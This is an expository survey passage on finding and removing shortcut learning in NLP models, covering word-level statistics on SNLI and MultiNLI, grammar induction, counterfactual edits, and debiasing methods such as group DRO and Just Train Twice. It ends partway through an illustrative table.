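# Finding unknown shortcuts in language-model tasks, and using what is found to remove them

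## What a shortcut is and why it usually has to be found first

Many language-processing systems are classifiers, programs that read a text and give it a label such as "positive" or "toxic". Developers usually build one by fitting a model to thousands of examples that people have already labelled, and then measure its accuracy on further examples from the same source. If some incidental feature of the texts is correlated with the label, the model can score well by relying on that feature, and it will keep doing so even on texts where the correlation no longer holds. Researchers call this shortcut learning. They also use the terms spurious correlations, dataset bias and the Clever Hans effect, the last named after a horse that seemed to understand questions but was responding to the questioner's face.

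The standard example comes from film reviews. Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, fitted a logistic regression to 10,662 labelled review sentences. This kind of model gives every word a weight, adds up the weights of the words in a sentence and outputs "positive" if the total is above zero. "Enjoyable" and "masterpiece" got large positive weights, but so did "spielberg", because critics liked many of his films. "Seagal", the surname of an actor in martial-arts films, got a larger negative weight than "failure". Such weights can cause errors when a sentence criticises a director whose films are usually praised. If "spielberg" has a weight of +1.2 and "dull" a weight of −0.9 (invented figures), then "Spielberg is dull here" totals +0.3, and the classifier wrongly labels it positive.

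Neural models show the same pattern. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (2023) examined which words lie closest together inside a language model after training on reviews, and found "Spielberg" among the words of genuine praise. In *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021) describe a sentiment classifier that wrongly labelled a sentence positive. The sentence calls Spielberg a great spinner of yarns, then adds that "this time he just didn't do it for me". They attribute the error to the name, but the sentence also contains the word "great", so the mistake alone cannot show which word caused it.

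### Correlation, reliance and the task

A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the label in a given dataset, that a model relies on, and that the task is not meant to test. People often conflate these three conditions. The first concerns the dataset, and anyone can check it by counting. The second concerns a particular model. The third depends on what people want the classifier to do.

A model may not depend on a pattern in its training data, even if the pattern correlates strongly with a label. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) searched a natural language inference (NLI) dataset, where the task is to decide whether one sentence, the premise, entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another, the hypothesis. One pattern they found was "always" or "every" in the premise together with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis. It had an odds ratio of 10.01, meaning that the odds of the associated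 label were about ten times as high with the pattern as without it. They then trained BERT and RoBERTa, two widely used pre-trained language models, on the dataset and found that neither depended on the pattern.

Correlation also doesn't show whether the task allows a model to use a feature. In the sentiment dataset SST-2, the same search found sentiment words with a mean odds ratio of 4.94. A sentiment classifier is supposed to use these words, but their statistics look the same as a shortcut's. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, gives the example of a bird photographed with a lake in the background. The lake is a spurious cue if the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds by their bodies, but it is the evidence if the task is to classify by habitat, and the body is then the spurious cue. The survey defines a correlation as spurious if it links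 the label to a feature outside the task's set of relevant input features, however strong the correlation is. A shortcut exists once a model bases its decisions on such a correlation.

Somebody therefore has to decide what is relevant. Wang and Culotta asked annotators whether, all else being equal, they would expect a word to help determine the label. Two annotators gave the same answer for about 96% of the words, so the judgement is fairly consistent for single words in short texts.

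Work on shortcuts has three stages. Researchers first search a dataset or a model for candidate patterns (mining), then test whether a given model's output depends on a candidate (verification), and then change the data, the training or the model so that the model depends less on the pattern (mitigation).

### Groups, worst-group accuracy and counterfactual edits

Average accuracy conceals a shortcut whenever the examples that contradict it are rare. The usual remedy is to divide the test data into groups, one for each combination of a label and a state of the pattern. Here is an invented classifier on 1,000 reviews:

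| Group | Reviews | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, names Spielberg | 90 | 88 | 98% |
| Negative, names Spielberg | 10 | 2 | 20% |
| Positive, no Spielberg | 410 | 380 | 93% |
| Negative, no Spielberg | 490 | 460 | 94% |

The classifier gets 930 reviews right, an average accuracy of 93%. Its worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where it does worst, is 20%.

Sagawa and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, measured this gap in real data. In MultiNLI, a large NLI dataset, contradictions contain words such as "no" and "never" unusually often, because the people who wrote the examples found negation an easy way to contradict a sentence. Splitting the examples by their three labels and by whether they contain a negation word gives six groups. The smallest, entailment with a negation word, had 1,521 of the 206,175 training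 examples. A BERT model trained only to minimise average error reached 82.5% accuracy on average and 65.7% on its worst group.

A low score on one group is suggestive, but the reviews in that group may be hard for some other reason (perhaps people write about famous directors with more irony). A counterfactual edit gets closer to the cause. It rewrites one text so as to remove or add the pattern while leaving the correct answer as it was. Change "Spielberg's latest is slow and dull" to "The director's latest is slow and dull", and the right answer is negative both times. If the model's probability for "positive" drops from 0.70 to 0.25, the edit has moved it by 45 percentage points. Ravuru and Srivastava average this difference,

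$$\Delta p = p(y \mid x_{\text{edited}}) - p(y \mid x_{\text{original}}),$$

over many pairs, where $y$ is the label that goes with the pattern. They count the pattern as one the model uses only if removing it lowers the probability by more than a set margin and the drop is statistically significant. They also concede a limit: no rewrite can hold every other property of a sentence fixed, so the number measures the effect of the edit, of which the pattern is the intended part.

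In this literature, "counterfactual" can also mean an edit that reverses the correct answer. *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals* (2020) pairs "Terrible movie" with "Fantastic movie". With such pairs in the training data, "movie" appears under both labels and no longer helps predict the label. From here on, a counterfactual edit always means one that keeps the correct answer.

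### Why most remedies need a named target

A developer could try to fix the invented classifier by balancing its training data so that negative reviews naming Spielberg are as common as positive ones, but would first have to know that the name matters. Someone who grouped the same 1,000 reviews by label alone would find that 468 of 500 positive reviews and 462 of 500 negative ones were classified correctly, and would see no sign of the problem.

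Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), the method that Sagawa and colleagues studied, has the same requirement built into its formula. Ordinary training picks the parameters $\theta$ that minimise the average loss. Group DRO picks the ones that minimise the loss of whichever group currently fares worst:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{g} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\big[\ell(\theta;(x,y))\big].$$

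The maximum is taken over groups $g$, so every training example needs a group tag. With these tags, and with training stopped early to keep the model from memorising its examples, worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI rose from 66.0% to 77.7%, while average accuracy fell from 82.8% to 81.4%. The tags were based on earlier studies that had already identified negation words as a shortcut.

Masking blanks out chosen words or drops them from the vocabulary, so it needs a list of those words. A poor list might include "masterpiece", and removing that word would discard real evidence. Even a good list can lower performance on some sentences. When Wang and Culotta removed the words most likely to be spurious, performance improved by up to 20 points of AUC (the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one) on film-review sentences where those words suggested the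 wrong label. It fell by about 20 points on sentences where they suggested the right one. Whether average performance rises or falls depends on how many sentences of each kind there are.

Concept erasure edits a model's internal activations, the lists of numbers it computes while processing a text. It finds the direction in which these numbers vary with a concept, such as the mention of a religion, and removes the variation along that direction. Finding the direction requires examples labeled as having or lacking the concept, so someone must identify the concept first.

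Some methods don't require anyone to name the shortcut, for instance those that give extra weight to the examples a deliberately weak model gets wrong. A later section covers these methods.

### Known and unknown types

Researchers work in one of two settings. In the known-type setting, they start from a category of shortcut, such as negation words or word overlap between two sentences, and build tests and remedies for it. In the unknown-type setting, they start from a task and a dataset, without knowing which shortcuts the dataset contains or how many.

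Most research on prompted models falls in the first setting. Song, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning*, surveyed studies of models that receive a few solved examples in the prompt and no further training. They report that most of those studies assume either that the models are vulnerable or that the types of shortcut are known, and then measure performance under them. They call this a strong and idealised assumption that may fail on a new task, and they propose using interpretability methods to look for shortcuts beforehand. Reviews of smaller, fine-tuned models are slightly less one-sided. Du, He and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding*, describe mitigation methods for both settings, but add that most rely on people's intuitions about what a bias looks like, and that even specialists do not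 know all the biases in a language task. Bihani and Rayz (2024), in *Learning Shortcuts*, list unknown dataset biases among the field's open problems.

People can guess only a few shortcuts in advance. In one set of reviews examined in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals*, "film" went with high ratings and "movie" with low ones, and a classifier labelled "Really good movie" negative. Few people would have listed "movie" as a hazard beforehand. An incomplete list is also risky because a model trained not to use one shortcut may start using another that nobody listed. This problem comes up again with reward models.

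### Why the training data cannot settle the matter

No algorithm, however clever, can tell shortcuts from genuine evidence by studying the training examples alone. A very small case shows why.

Two yes-or-no features describe each review: $a$ is 1 if the review contains a word of praise, and $b$ is 1 if it names Spielberg. In the training set, 50 positive reviews have $a=b=1$ and 50 negative reviews have $a=b=0$. A classifier that uses only $a$ and one that uses only $b$ both get all 100 reviews right. If each assigns probability 0.9 to the answer it gives, each has an average loss of $-\ln 0.9 \approx 0.105$. Any training procedure that ranks classifiers by their loss must rank these two equally. They disagree only on reviews with $a \neq b$, such as a negative review that names Spielberg and contains no word of praise, and the training set has no such reviews.

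Real datasets usually contain some examples that go against a shortcut, and these exceptions help. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) found that pre-trained models resist shortcuts largely by generalising from these few examples, and fail when there are too few of them. This gives some reason to hope that a handful of exceptions would lead a model to learn the intended task instead of the shortcut.

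Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, showed that the tie can survive any number of exceptions. They take two binary features, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and a label $Y$, with this distribution:

| Features that agree with the label | Share of examples |
|---|---|
| Both | 63.75% |
| Only $X_1$ | 11.25% |
| Only $X_2$ | 21.25% |
| Neither | 3.75% |

Each feature now has many counterexamples, and two different histories explain the table equally well. In the first, $X_1$ determines the label with 75% reliability, and $X_2$ is a by-product that matches the label 80% of the time in one half of the data and 90% in the other. In the second, $X_2$ determines the label with 85% reliability, and $X_1$ is a by-product that matches the label 80% of the time in one half and 70% in the other. The two histories produce identical frequencies when the halves are pooled, so the examples where the features disagree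 don't show which feature is the shortcut.

Lin and colleagues represented the two histories with two image datasets of coloured handwritten digits, each using two colours. Shape was the genuine feature in one dataset and colour in the other. At test time, the other feature, the by-product, agreed with the label only 10% of the time. EIIL, which infers a division of the data from the behaviour of an ordinarily trained model, scored 67.2% where shape was genuine but only 17.8% where colour was. Ordinary training scored 14.5% where shape was genuine and 80.1% where colour was. Invariant risk minimisation, which was given the true division into halves and looked for features that related to the label in the same way in both, scored 66.4% where shape was genuine and 84.7% where colour was.

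The general theorem assumes that the label is a fixed function of some "invariant" features plus independent noise, and that the observed input mixes invariant and spurious features without losing information about either. It also assumes that the data come from several environments, meaning collection conditions that differ in their spurious correlations, and that no example is marked with its environment. Under a further mild condition on the joint distribution of the spurious features and the label, there is always a second way to divide the features that counts at least some of the original spurious features as invariant and generates exactly the same distribution of inputs and labels. Because the distribution is the same, collecting more examples from the same mixture does not help tell the two divisions apart.

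The input-label pairs don't rule out either history, but anyone who knows how people read digits will reject the one in which ink colour makes a digit a 1. That knowledge is not in the pairs. Lin and colleagues use "invariant" to mean the direct causes of the label, which is narrower than "licensed by the task". The broader notion still requires outside information, because what a task licenses is even less a property of the data.

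### Where the missing information comes from

A miner, then, needs something from outside, either extra data or an assumption built into the method. Lin and colleagues give two conditions that extra data must meet to be useful in their setting, where each example comes with a side variable $Z$, such as a date or a place. First, once the genuine features are known, a division of the data based on $Z$ must give no further information about the label. Second, for every spurious feature, there must be some division based on $Z$ across which the feature's relation to the label changes. They also show that dividing examples by their labels, or by assigning each input-label pair its own place, breaks the first condition, which rules out the obvious approach of computing $Z$ from the training set.

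The amount of side information also affects worst-case accuracy. On a task of recognising smiles in celebrity photographs, with gender deliberately made a spurious cue, ordinary training reached a worst-case test accuracy of 47.6%. The proposed method also reached 47.6% with one side annotation per picture, but 63.5% with four and 67.3% with seven. Invariant risk minimisation, which was given the data divided by gender itself, reached 75.0%.

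For text, the outside information has taken several forms, and each can mislead. Wang and colleagues use a second dataset, and suspect a word if it matters a great deal to a model on film reviews but hardly at all on kitchenware reviews. Ravuru and Srivastava object that datasets built under the same annotation rules tend to share their shortcuts, so comparing two such datasets would miss them. A weak model can replace a list of shortcuts if weak models are assumed to learn shortcuts first. EIIL relies on a related assumption about its first-stage model, and its 17.8% is the result of that assumption being wrong. People can also supply the judgement directly, and Wang and Culotta needed 200 to 300 hand-labelled words to train a second classifier that sorts the rest. Ravuru and Srivastava have a large language model propose candidates, using what it has learned about how people write. Their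 search admits only patterns that a short program can check in the text, so it misses shortcuts that lie in a review's topic or style.

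## Natural language inference: searching the dataset for patterns that predict the label

In natural language inference, the label describes how two sentences relate. In 2018 two research groups found that a classifier that sees only one of the sentences often does far better than guessing, though it should do only a little better. Both groups studied the Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset (SNLI), which has about 550,000 sentence pairs. Its premises are photo captions. For each caption, crowdworkers wrote one hypothesis that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false.

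Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, trained a neural classifier on the hypotheses alone. It labelled 69.0% of SNLI's test examples correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. It also beat the most-common-label score on five of the nine other NLI datasets they tried. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, reached 67.0% on SNLI and 53.9% on MultiNLI with a simpler classifier that uses only single words and pairs of neighbouring words from the hypothesis. Researchers still use this hypothesis-only baseline. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) builds it with ELECTRA, a pre-trained language model. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized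 Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, used a small ELECTRA model, which scored 61.6% on SNLI with the hypothesis alone and 89.4% with both sentences.

A high score from a hypothesis-only classifier shows that something in the hypotheses predicts the label, but not what it is or whether using it is legitimate for the task. In one of the ten datasets, the hypotheses are about the participants in an event. The classifier scored 86.6% there, above the best published result of 80.6%, partly because a hypothesis such as "Experts were sentient" is obviously true without a premise. The hypotheses in another dataset were made by replacing a word with a supposed paraphrase, and bad replacements left ungrammatical sentences. Only 20% of 50 hypotheses that the classifier correctly labelled "not entailed" were grammatical, compared with 88% of 50 that it correctly labelled "entailed". The score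 doesn't distinguish knowing that experts are sentient, which is a kind of understanding, from spotting broken grammar, which is not.

Gururangan and colleagues also tested models that read both sentences. They split SNLI's test set by whether the hypothesis-only classifier had labeled each example correctly. The best of three models scored 93.4% on the examples the classifier got right and 72.7% on the rest. Reliance on cues in the hypothesis would produce such a gap, though the examples the classifier got wrong may also involve harder inferences.

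### Which words give the label away

To find the cues, Gururangan and colleagues computed the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between each word $w$ and each label $l$:

$$\text{PMI}(w,l)=\log\frac{p(w,l)}{p(w)\,p(l)}=\log\frac{p(l\mid w)}{p(l)}.$$

PMI is zero when the label is equally common with and without the word, and positive when the label is more common with the word. In SNLI, the words with the highest PMI for contradiction were "nobody", "sleeping", "no", "tv" and "cat". "Outdoors", "instrument" and "animal" were associated with entailment, and "tall" and "sad" with neutral.

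These words reflect how annotators write hypotheses quickly. Someone who is asleep isn't doing what the caption describes, and many of the photos show dogs, so mentioning a cat is an easy way to write a false hypothesis. The instructions probably contributed too. For the sample premise "Two dogs are running through a field", they gave "There are animals outdoors" as the entailed hypothesis and a neutral one that ended "to catch a stick". The annotators' neutral hypotheses also contained phrases of purpose like this one.

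Hypothesis length also helped predict the label. The median neutral hypothesis had 9 tokens (roughly, words), while 60% of entailed ones had 7 or fewer. Some workers apparently wrote entailed hypotheses by deleting words from the premise, since 8.8% of entailed hypotheses used only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. None of the top five contradiction words appeared in more than 3.2% of contradiction hypotheses, so the classifier's 67% accuracy must come from many small cues.

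### A significance test for every word

PMI ignores how often a word occurs, so a word that appears once in the whole dataset gets the highest possible score. Gururangan and colleagues dampened this by adding 100 to every count. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, replaced the ranking with a statistical test:

$$z=\frac{\hat p(l\mid w)-p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of times the word occurs, $\hat p(l\mid w)$ is the share of those occurrences with label $l$, and $p_0$ is the share expected if the word carried no information, which is 1/3 in SNLI. The value of $z$ is the gap between the two shares, measured in standard errors. Testing all of SNLI's roughly 28,000 distinct words would produce many false alarms, so they divided the permitted error rate of 0.01 by 28,000, which puts the cut-off at a $z$ of about 5.

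Here are three cases with invented counts:

| Word | Occurrences | Share with its commonest label | PMI | $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "snowplough" | 6 | 100% | 1.10 | 3.5 |
| "with" | 20,000 | 40% | 0.18 | 20.0 |
| "with", in a dataset 1/100 the size | 200 | 40% | 0.18 | 2.0 |

For "with" in the large dataset, the gap is 0.400 − 0.333 = 0.067 and the standard error is $\sqrt{0.222/20{,}000}=0.0033$, so $z$ is 20. PMI ranks "snowplough" far above "with", but six occurrences are too few to rule out chance, and the test flags "with" instead. In the real SNLI dataset, the words with the highest $z$ were "for" and "to" for the neutral label and "there" for the entailment label.

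The last two rows show why larger datasets flag more words. The skew towards the label is 40% in both, but the standard error shrinks with the square root of $n$, so a hundred times as much data makes $z$ ten times as large. Gardner and colleagues explain why the skew persists as a dataset grows. Suppose there are two labels, and a writer who has used "amazing" in a negative example discards that example with probability $r$ and starts again. For every positive example with "amazing", $1-r$ negative ones survive, so the positive share of examples containing the word settles at $1/(2-r)$. With $r=0.1$ that is 52.6%, however many examples the writer produces. At that share, $z$ passes a cut-off of 5 after about 9,000 occurrences of the word. When Gardner and colleagues ran the test on 24% of SNLI, it flagged far fewer words.

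A flagged word may therefore be only weakly correlated with the label. To test whether models learn such weak correlations, Gardner and colleagues gave single words as input to an ALBERT model (a compact variant of BERT) trained on SNLI. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest $z$ with the 50 with the lowest. The model's average probability for the label was higher for the high-$z$ words, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. Because these are averages over inputs unlike any real example, they show a general leaning but don't show that the model depends on a given word in a full sentence.

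### From words to phrases and sentence structure

Counting also works for longer patterns. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) computed the PMI between the label and phrases of up to four tokens in a causal-reasoning dataset whose variables are named with letters. Phrases that helped predict the label included "a cause (for)" and "for D (but)". These phrases inspired two robustness tests, one that paraphrases the hypothesis and one that renames the variables.

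Román Jaimes ranked pairs of neighbouring words in SNLI. Local mutual information, a common statistic, multiplies the log ratio in PMI by the number of times the phrase and label occur together. It ranked "in the" first for contradiction, although only 42% of the pair's occurrences carry that label. Román Jaimes replaced the count with its logarithm. "Nobody is" then ranked first, with all 1,784 of its occurrences labelled contradiction, and every pair in the top 15 had that label at least 83% of the time. In the invented example above, the logarithmic version gives "snowplough" 1.97 and "with" 1.64, which reverses the order given by the $z$-test.

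None of these counts can capture a relation between the two sentences, such as "man" in the premise becoming "woman" in the hypothesis. In *Finding Dataset Shortcuts with Grammar Induction*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2022) capture such relations by learning a grammar from the dataset. The grammar is a set of rules, each with a probability, that expand abstract symbols into phrases and finally into words. It generates both sentences from a single tree whose leaves are pairs. The leaf "man/woman" means that "woman" replaces "man", and "ε/tall" means that "tall" is added, where ε marks an empty slot.

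The method first fits the rules to the sentence pairs without looking at the labels, then finds the likeliest tree for each pair. Each complete branch of a tree becomes a yes-or-no feature $Z$, and the method ranks these features by their mutual information with the label $Y$, which is PMI averaged over all combinations:

$$I(Z;Y)=\sum_{z}\sum_{y}p(z,y)\log\frac{p(z,y)}{p(z)\,p(y)}.$$

Finally, the method groups high-ranking branches that grow from the same symbol, so that "man/woman" and "dog/cat" appear as one pattern. In about 65,000 SNLI training pairs, such opposed subjects occurred 1,235 times, 91.1% of them in contradictions. Opposed verbs such as "standing/sitting" occurred 695 times, 92.6% of them in contradictions, and added adjectives occurred 1,945 times, 72.1% of them in neutral pairs. On film reviews, a single-sentence version of the method found numerical ratings and a group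 of actors and directors, including Steven Seagal, whose names were associated with negative reviews.

Friedman and colleagues then looked for signs that models use the patterns. BERT was right on 99.4% of validation pairs where opposed verbs went with a contradiction and 55.6% where they did not, though the second figure is rough because it probably comes from only a dozen or so pairs. They also built new test pairs. In one, they took the premise "Two black dogs splash around on the beach" and a hypothesis about the dogs playing with a ball, and made the ball white. Black dogs can play with a white ball, so this isn't a contradiction. BERT wrongly answered "contradiction" for at least one edit in 71.1% of 281 such sets of edits, counting only originals it had labelled correctly. The corresponding error rate was 45.6% for added adjectives and 21.8% for general words such as "person" in place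 of "man".

This precision takes a lot of computing time, which grows with the cube of the product of the two sentences' lengths, so they left out about the longest fifth of SNLI. The grammar also assumes that one tree fits both sentences, which is reasonable for short captions but less so for freer text. A later section covers the search by Ravuru and Srivastava, which needs no grammar because a language model proposes the patterns.

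### Putting people or a model into the search

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2022) built *ShortcutLens*, a visual tool for people who create datasets. It lists every template of one or two slots, where each slot holds a word or a part of speech and the distance between slots is fixed. It keeps templates with enough coverage (the number of matching examples) and productivity (the share of those examples that have the most common label among them). They tested it on single-sentence tasks and left NLI to future work.

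In CoLA, a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical English sentences, a specialist searched for templates with at least 50 matches and 90% productivity. One template the search found was a word like "the", then any word, then "will", which was associated with the label "grammatical". About 69% of all the sentences are grammatical, so a template that barely met both thresholds would have a $z$ of about 3.2, and a search over thousands of templates will find some that strong by chance. The tool was more useful on a Chinese dataset about spatial language. One template there combined a number with "in", and all its matches in the test set had the same surrounding wording, because the dataset's builders had made many items by altering one sentence. The specialist concluded that labels should be balanced within each group of items made this way.

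Haraguchi, Shirai and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Highly Influential Shortcut Reasoning*, started from a trained model, RoBERTa fine-tuned on MultiNLI. An attribution method scores how much each word contributed to a prediction. The search blanks out words, starting with the least important, until the prediction changes. The words left just before the change become a trigger for the original predicted label. Each trigger must then pass three tests. On MultiNLI, when the trigger is present and the model predicts its label, the prediction must usually be correct. On ANLI, a harder, adversarially built dataset, the model must still predict that label for most examples containing the trigger. It must also do worse on those examples than on ANLI as a whole.

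| Trigger in the hypothesis | Label | Correct on MultiNLI when the model gives this label | How often the model gives it on ANLI | Change in F1 on ANLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "never" | contradiction | 99.3% | 80.3% | −9.0 |
| "not" | contradiction | 94.5% | 55.0% | −55.6 |
| "soon" | neutral | 100.0% | 64.1% | −6.5 |
| "is", "always" | neutral | 96.6% | 60.8% | −5.2 |

F1 is an accuracy-like score that balances missed cases against false alarms. Earlier work had identified negation, but "soon" and "is always" were new. The last column estimates harm, which counting in one dataset can't do. By this estimate, "not" is far more harmful than "never", although the model gives the associated label less often for "not". The estimate is still a correlation, and examples with "not" may be harder in ANLI for other reasons. Haraguchi and colleagues acknowledge that they can't validate the triggers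 they find. In sentiment data, their search flagged "worst", "Excellent" and "Perfect", which they defend by arguing that a sentiment word alone doesn't determine a review's label.

### May a single word be evidence?

That defence comes close to the premise behind the $z$-test. Setting $p_0$ to 1/3 for every word assumes that no word should be informative about the label on its own. Gardner and colleagues call tasks that fit this assumption competency problems. They argue that meaning comes from how words combine, and that a competent reader would not judge a review by "amazing" alone, since the word can also be negated or used sarcastically. They grant that someone who only wants an accurate sentiment classifier should use the correlation, but they are concerned with datasets meant to test understanding.

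Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that this treats very different words alike. Suppose "pizza" and "amazing" both predict praise in a set of restaurant reviews. It is easy to imagine a reviewer who dislikes pizza, but hard to imagine one who uses "amazing" as an insult. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" in "the pizza was amazing" doesn't change the sentiment, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it.

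Eisenstein makes this point precise with a toy grammar in which every sentence has a topic, a verb that may be negated, and an adjective. No part predicts sentiment by itself only if the topics are balanced and reviewers negate the verb exactly half the time, writing "wasn't disappointing" as often as "was great". Real reviewers don't write this way, so almost any natural dataset will fail the test. Even in the balanced case, changing "was" to "wasn't" still reverses the sentiment. Whether a word predicts the label therefore doesn't show whether it affects the label, and Eisenstein concludes that only knowledge of the task can identify the harmful correlations. Gardner and colleagues used such knowledge when they tested which word a prepositional phrase belongs to. They exempted some strongly skewed combinations, such as "have" with "of", because English grammar nearly determines the answer.

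Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, offer a way to sort the words. Write $Y(\cdot)$ for the label that an example would have after a change to feature $X$. For a value $x$ and label $y$, averaged over contexts, they define the probability of necessity (PN) and the probability of sufficiency (PS):

$$\text{PN}=p\big(Y(X\neq x)\neq y \mid X=x,\,Y=y\big),\qquad \text{PS}=p\big(Y(X=x)=y \mid X\neq x,\,Y\neq y\big).$$

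PN is the chance that removing the feature changes the label, and PS is the chance that adding it produces the label. "Spielberg" scores low on both. "Not" has a low PS, since plenty of negated hypotheses are true, but a high PN. For example, "The differential will not grow" contradicts a premise about growth, and removing "not" removes the contradiction. They concede to Gardner and colleagues that hardly any word is sufficient in every context, but deny that a model should therefore ignore "not", which even a perfect reader needs.

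Their experiments support treating the two kinds differently. They added "!!" to some MultiNLI hypotheses so that it correlated with the "neutral" label, and compared this irrelevant mark with word overlap between the premise and hypothesis, which is often needed to determine the label. Erasing "!!" from a model's internal activations barely changed accuracy, but erasing word overlap sharply reduced accuracy on the examples where overlap is misleading, which the erasure was meant to help.

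The distinction also complicates testing. RoBERTa-large correctly classified 93.6% of MultiNLI pairs with high overlap and no entailment, but only 56.2% of such pairs in HANS, a 2019 test set built to detect models that predict entailment from overlap. Joshi and colleagues point out that HANS also requires the model to understand constructions that are rare in MultiNLI, such as some passives, so the shortcut may not explain all of the low score.

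### Acting on a list of flagged words

Counting finds only candidate patterns, and a model may not use all of them. The remedy also depends on whether the task needs the word. A developer can safely hide "spielberg" from a classifier, but hiding "not" would remove information the task needs.

Deleting examples is risky as well. Gururangan and colleagues note that removing every contradiction containing "no" would make the word predict the other two labels. Román Jaimes adds examples instead. For hypotheses that contain one of the 20 top-ranked word pairs for a label, a language model rewrites the premise so that the correct label changes. For the hypothesis "The boys are outside", for instance, the new premise puts the boys on a trampoline indoors. The word pair stays in the hypothesis and now appears under conflicting labels. Two language models must approve each rewrite.

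After training on these pairs mixed with ordinary ones, the small ELECTRA labelled both members of a test pair correctly 81.0% of the time, up from 63.5%. Its accuracy on SNLI fell only from 89.4% to 88.4%. The same rewriting procedure produced the training and test pairs, so some of the gain may come from familiarity with that style of edit. Without a comparison with rewrites of randomly chosen examples, the results also don't show how much the list contributed.

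Friedman and colleagues give a more direct comparison. They trained BERT to correct the errors of a simple classifier whose only input was the grammar's rules. The error rate on their added-adjective tests fell from 45.6% to 29.4%, while a method that used no information about the patterns reached 39.3%. On the opposed-adjective tests, the error rate fell only from 71.1% to 68.7%, and they suggest that the training data contained too few exceptions to learn from.

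## Natural language inference: reducing reliance on shortcuts without naming them

In Friedman and colleagues' last experiment, the comparison method lowered BERT's error rate without any information about the patterns. Methods of this kind assume that shortcuts are easier to learn than the task itself, so they don't need a list of shortcuts. If that assumption is right, a weak or briefly trained model will have learned mostly shortcuts. The examples it answers correctly and confidently are probably ones that a shortcut solves, and its errors should include many examples where the shortcut fails. A second model trained with less weight on the confident correct answers, or more weight on the errors, should then rely less on the shortcut.

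### A briefly trained model as a detector

Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, first tested the assumption with a planted shortcut. They put a digit in front of the hypothesis in 30% of MultiNLI's training pairs. In 60% to 90% of these pairs, depending on the run, the digit encoded the correct label. Early in training, BERT scored 100% on test pairs with the right digit and almost 0% on pairs with a wrong one. A digit is a very easy cue to learn, so this result doesn't show that models also learn subtler shortcuts first.

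On the real MultiNLI data, the procedure has three steps:

1. Train a copy of BERT on only 2,000 random pairs, going through them three times. The size is right if this shallow model labels 60% to 70% of the unseen training pairs correctly and gives more than 90% of its answers a probability above 0.9. Checking this takes no knowledge of the shortcuts.
2. Run the shallow model on the remaining training pairs and record $p_b$, the probability it gives to each pair's correct label.
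3. Train the main BERT model on those pairs, multiplying each one's loss by $1-p_b$:

$$\mathcal{L}=-(1-p_b)\,\log p_d,$$

where $p_d$ is the main model's probability for the correct label. Suppose the shallow model gives "contradiction" a probability of 0.95 for every hypothesis containing "nobody" (an invented figure). A pair that really is a contradiction gets a weight of 0.05. If the correct label is "entailment" and the shallow model gives it 0.03, the weight is 0.97, so this one exception counts about as much as 19 ordinary pairs.

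Utama and colleagues also used $p_b$ in two other training methods. A product of experts multiplies the two models' probabilities during training, so the main model has little left to learn from pairs that the shallow model gets right. Confidence regularisation trains the main model to make less confident predictions on those pairs. For each method, they compared the shallow model with a detector built by people who already knew about word overlap. Ordinary BERT scored 61.5% on HANS.

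| HANS accuracy | Overlap named in advance | Nothing named | Nothing named, with annealing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | 69.2% | 68.6% | 69.7% |
| Product of experts | 67.9% | 68.5% | 66.8% |
| Confidence regularisation | 69.1% | 67.7% | 67.1% |

Knowing about word overlap therefore gave almost no advantage, even on the test designed around it. However, plain reweighting lowered accuracy on MultiNLI itself from 84.5% to 81.4%, probably because the shallow model picks up several shortcuts at once and the main model loses more of its training data. Annealing, which gradually evens out the weights during training, recovers part of this loss, but it has to stop before the weights become equal. On a paraphrase task, when the weights became fully equal by the end of training, performance on the challenge set fell back to that of ordinary training. Apparently, a model will still pick up a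 shortcut late in training if the examples where the shortcut works return at full weight.

*DBR* (2025) still uses this design. It trains its detector for a single pass over 1,000 to 3,000 examples, and reports higher accuracy on HANS with no drop in accuracy on the original data.

### Just Train Twice

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, use the first model's errors instead of its confidence. Their method, JTT, trains a model in the ordinary way for a limited number of passes and collects the training examples it gets wrong in an error set $E$. It then trains a fresh model in which each of those examples counts $\lambda$ times:

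$$J(\theta)=\sum_{i} w_i\,\ell_i(\theta),\qquad w_i=\lambda\ \text{if example } i \text{ is in } E,\ \text{otherwise } 1,$$

where $\ell_i$ is the fresh model's loss on example $i$.

Here is an invented training set of 10,000 pairs, simplified to two labels, in which negation goes with contradiction:

| Group | Pairs | First model wrong | Weighted count with $\lambda=6$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction, negation | 2,000 | 20 | 2,100 |
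| Contradiction, no negation | 3,000 | 600 | 6,000 |
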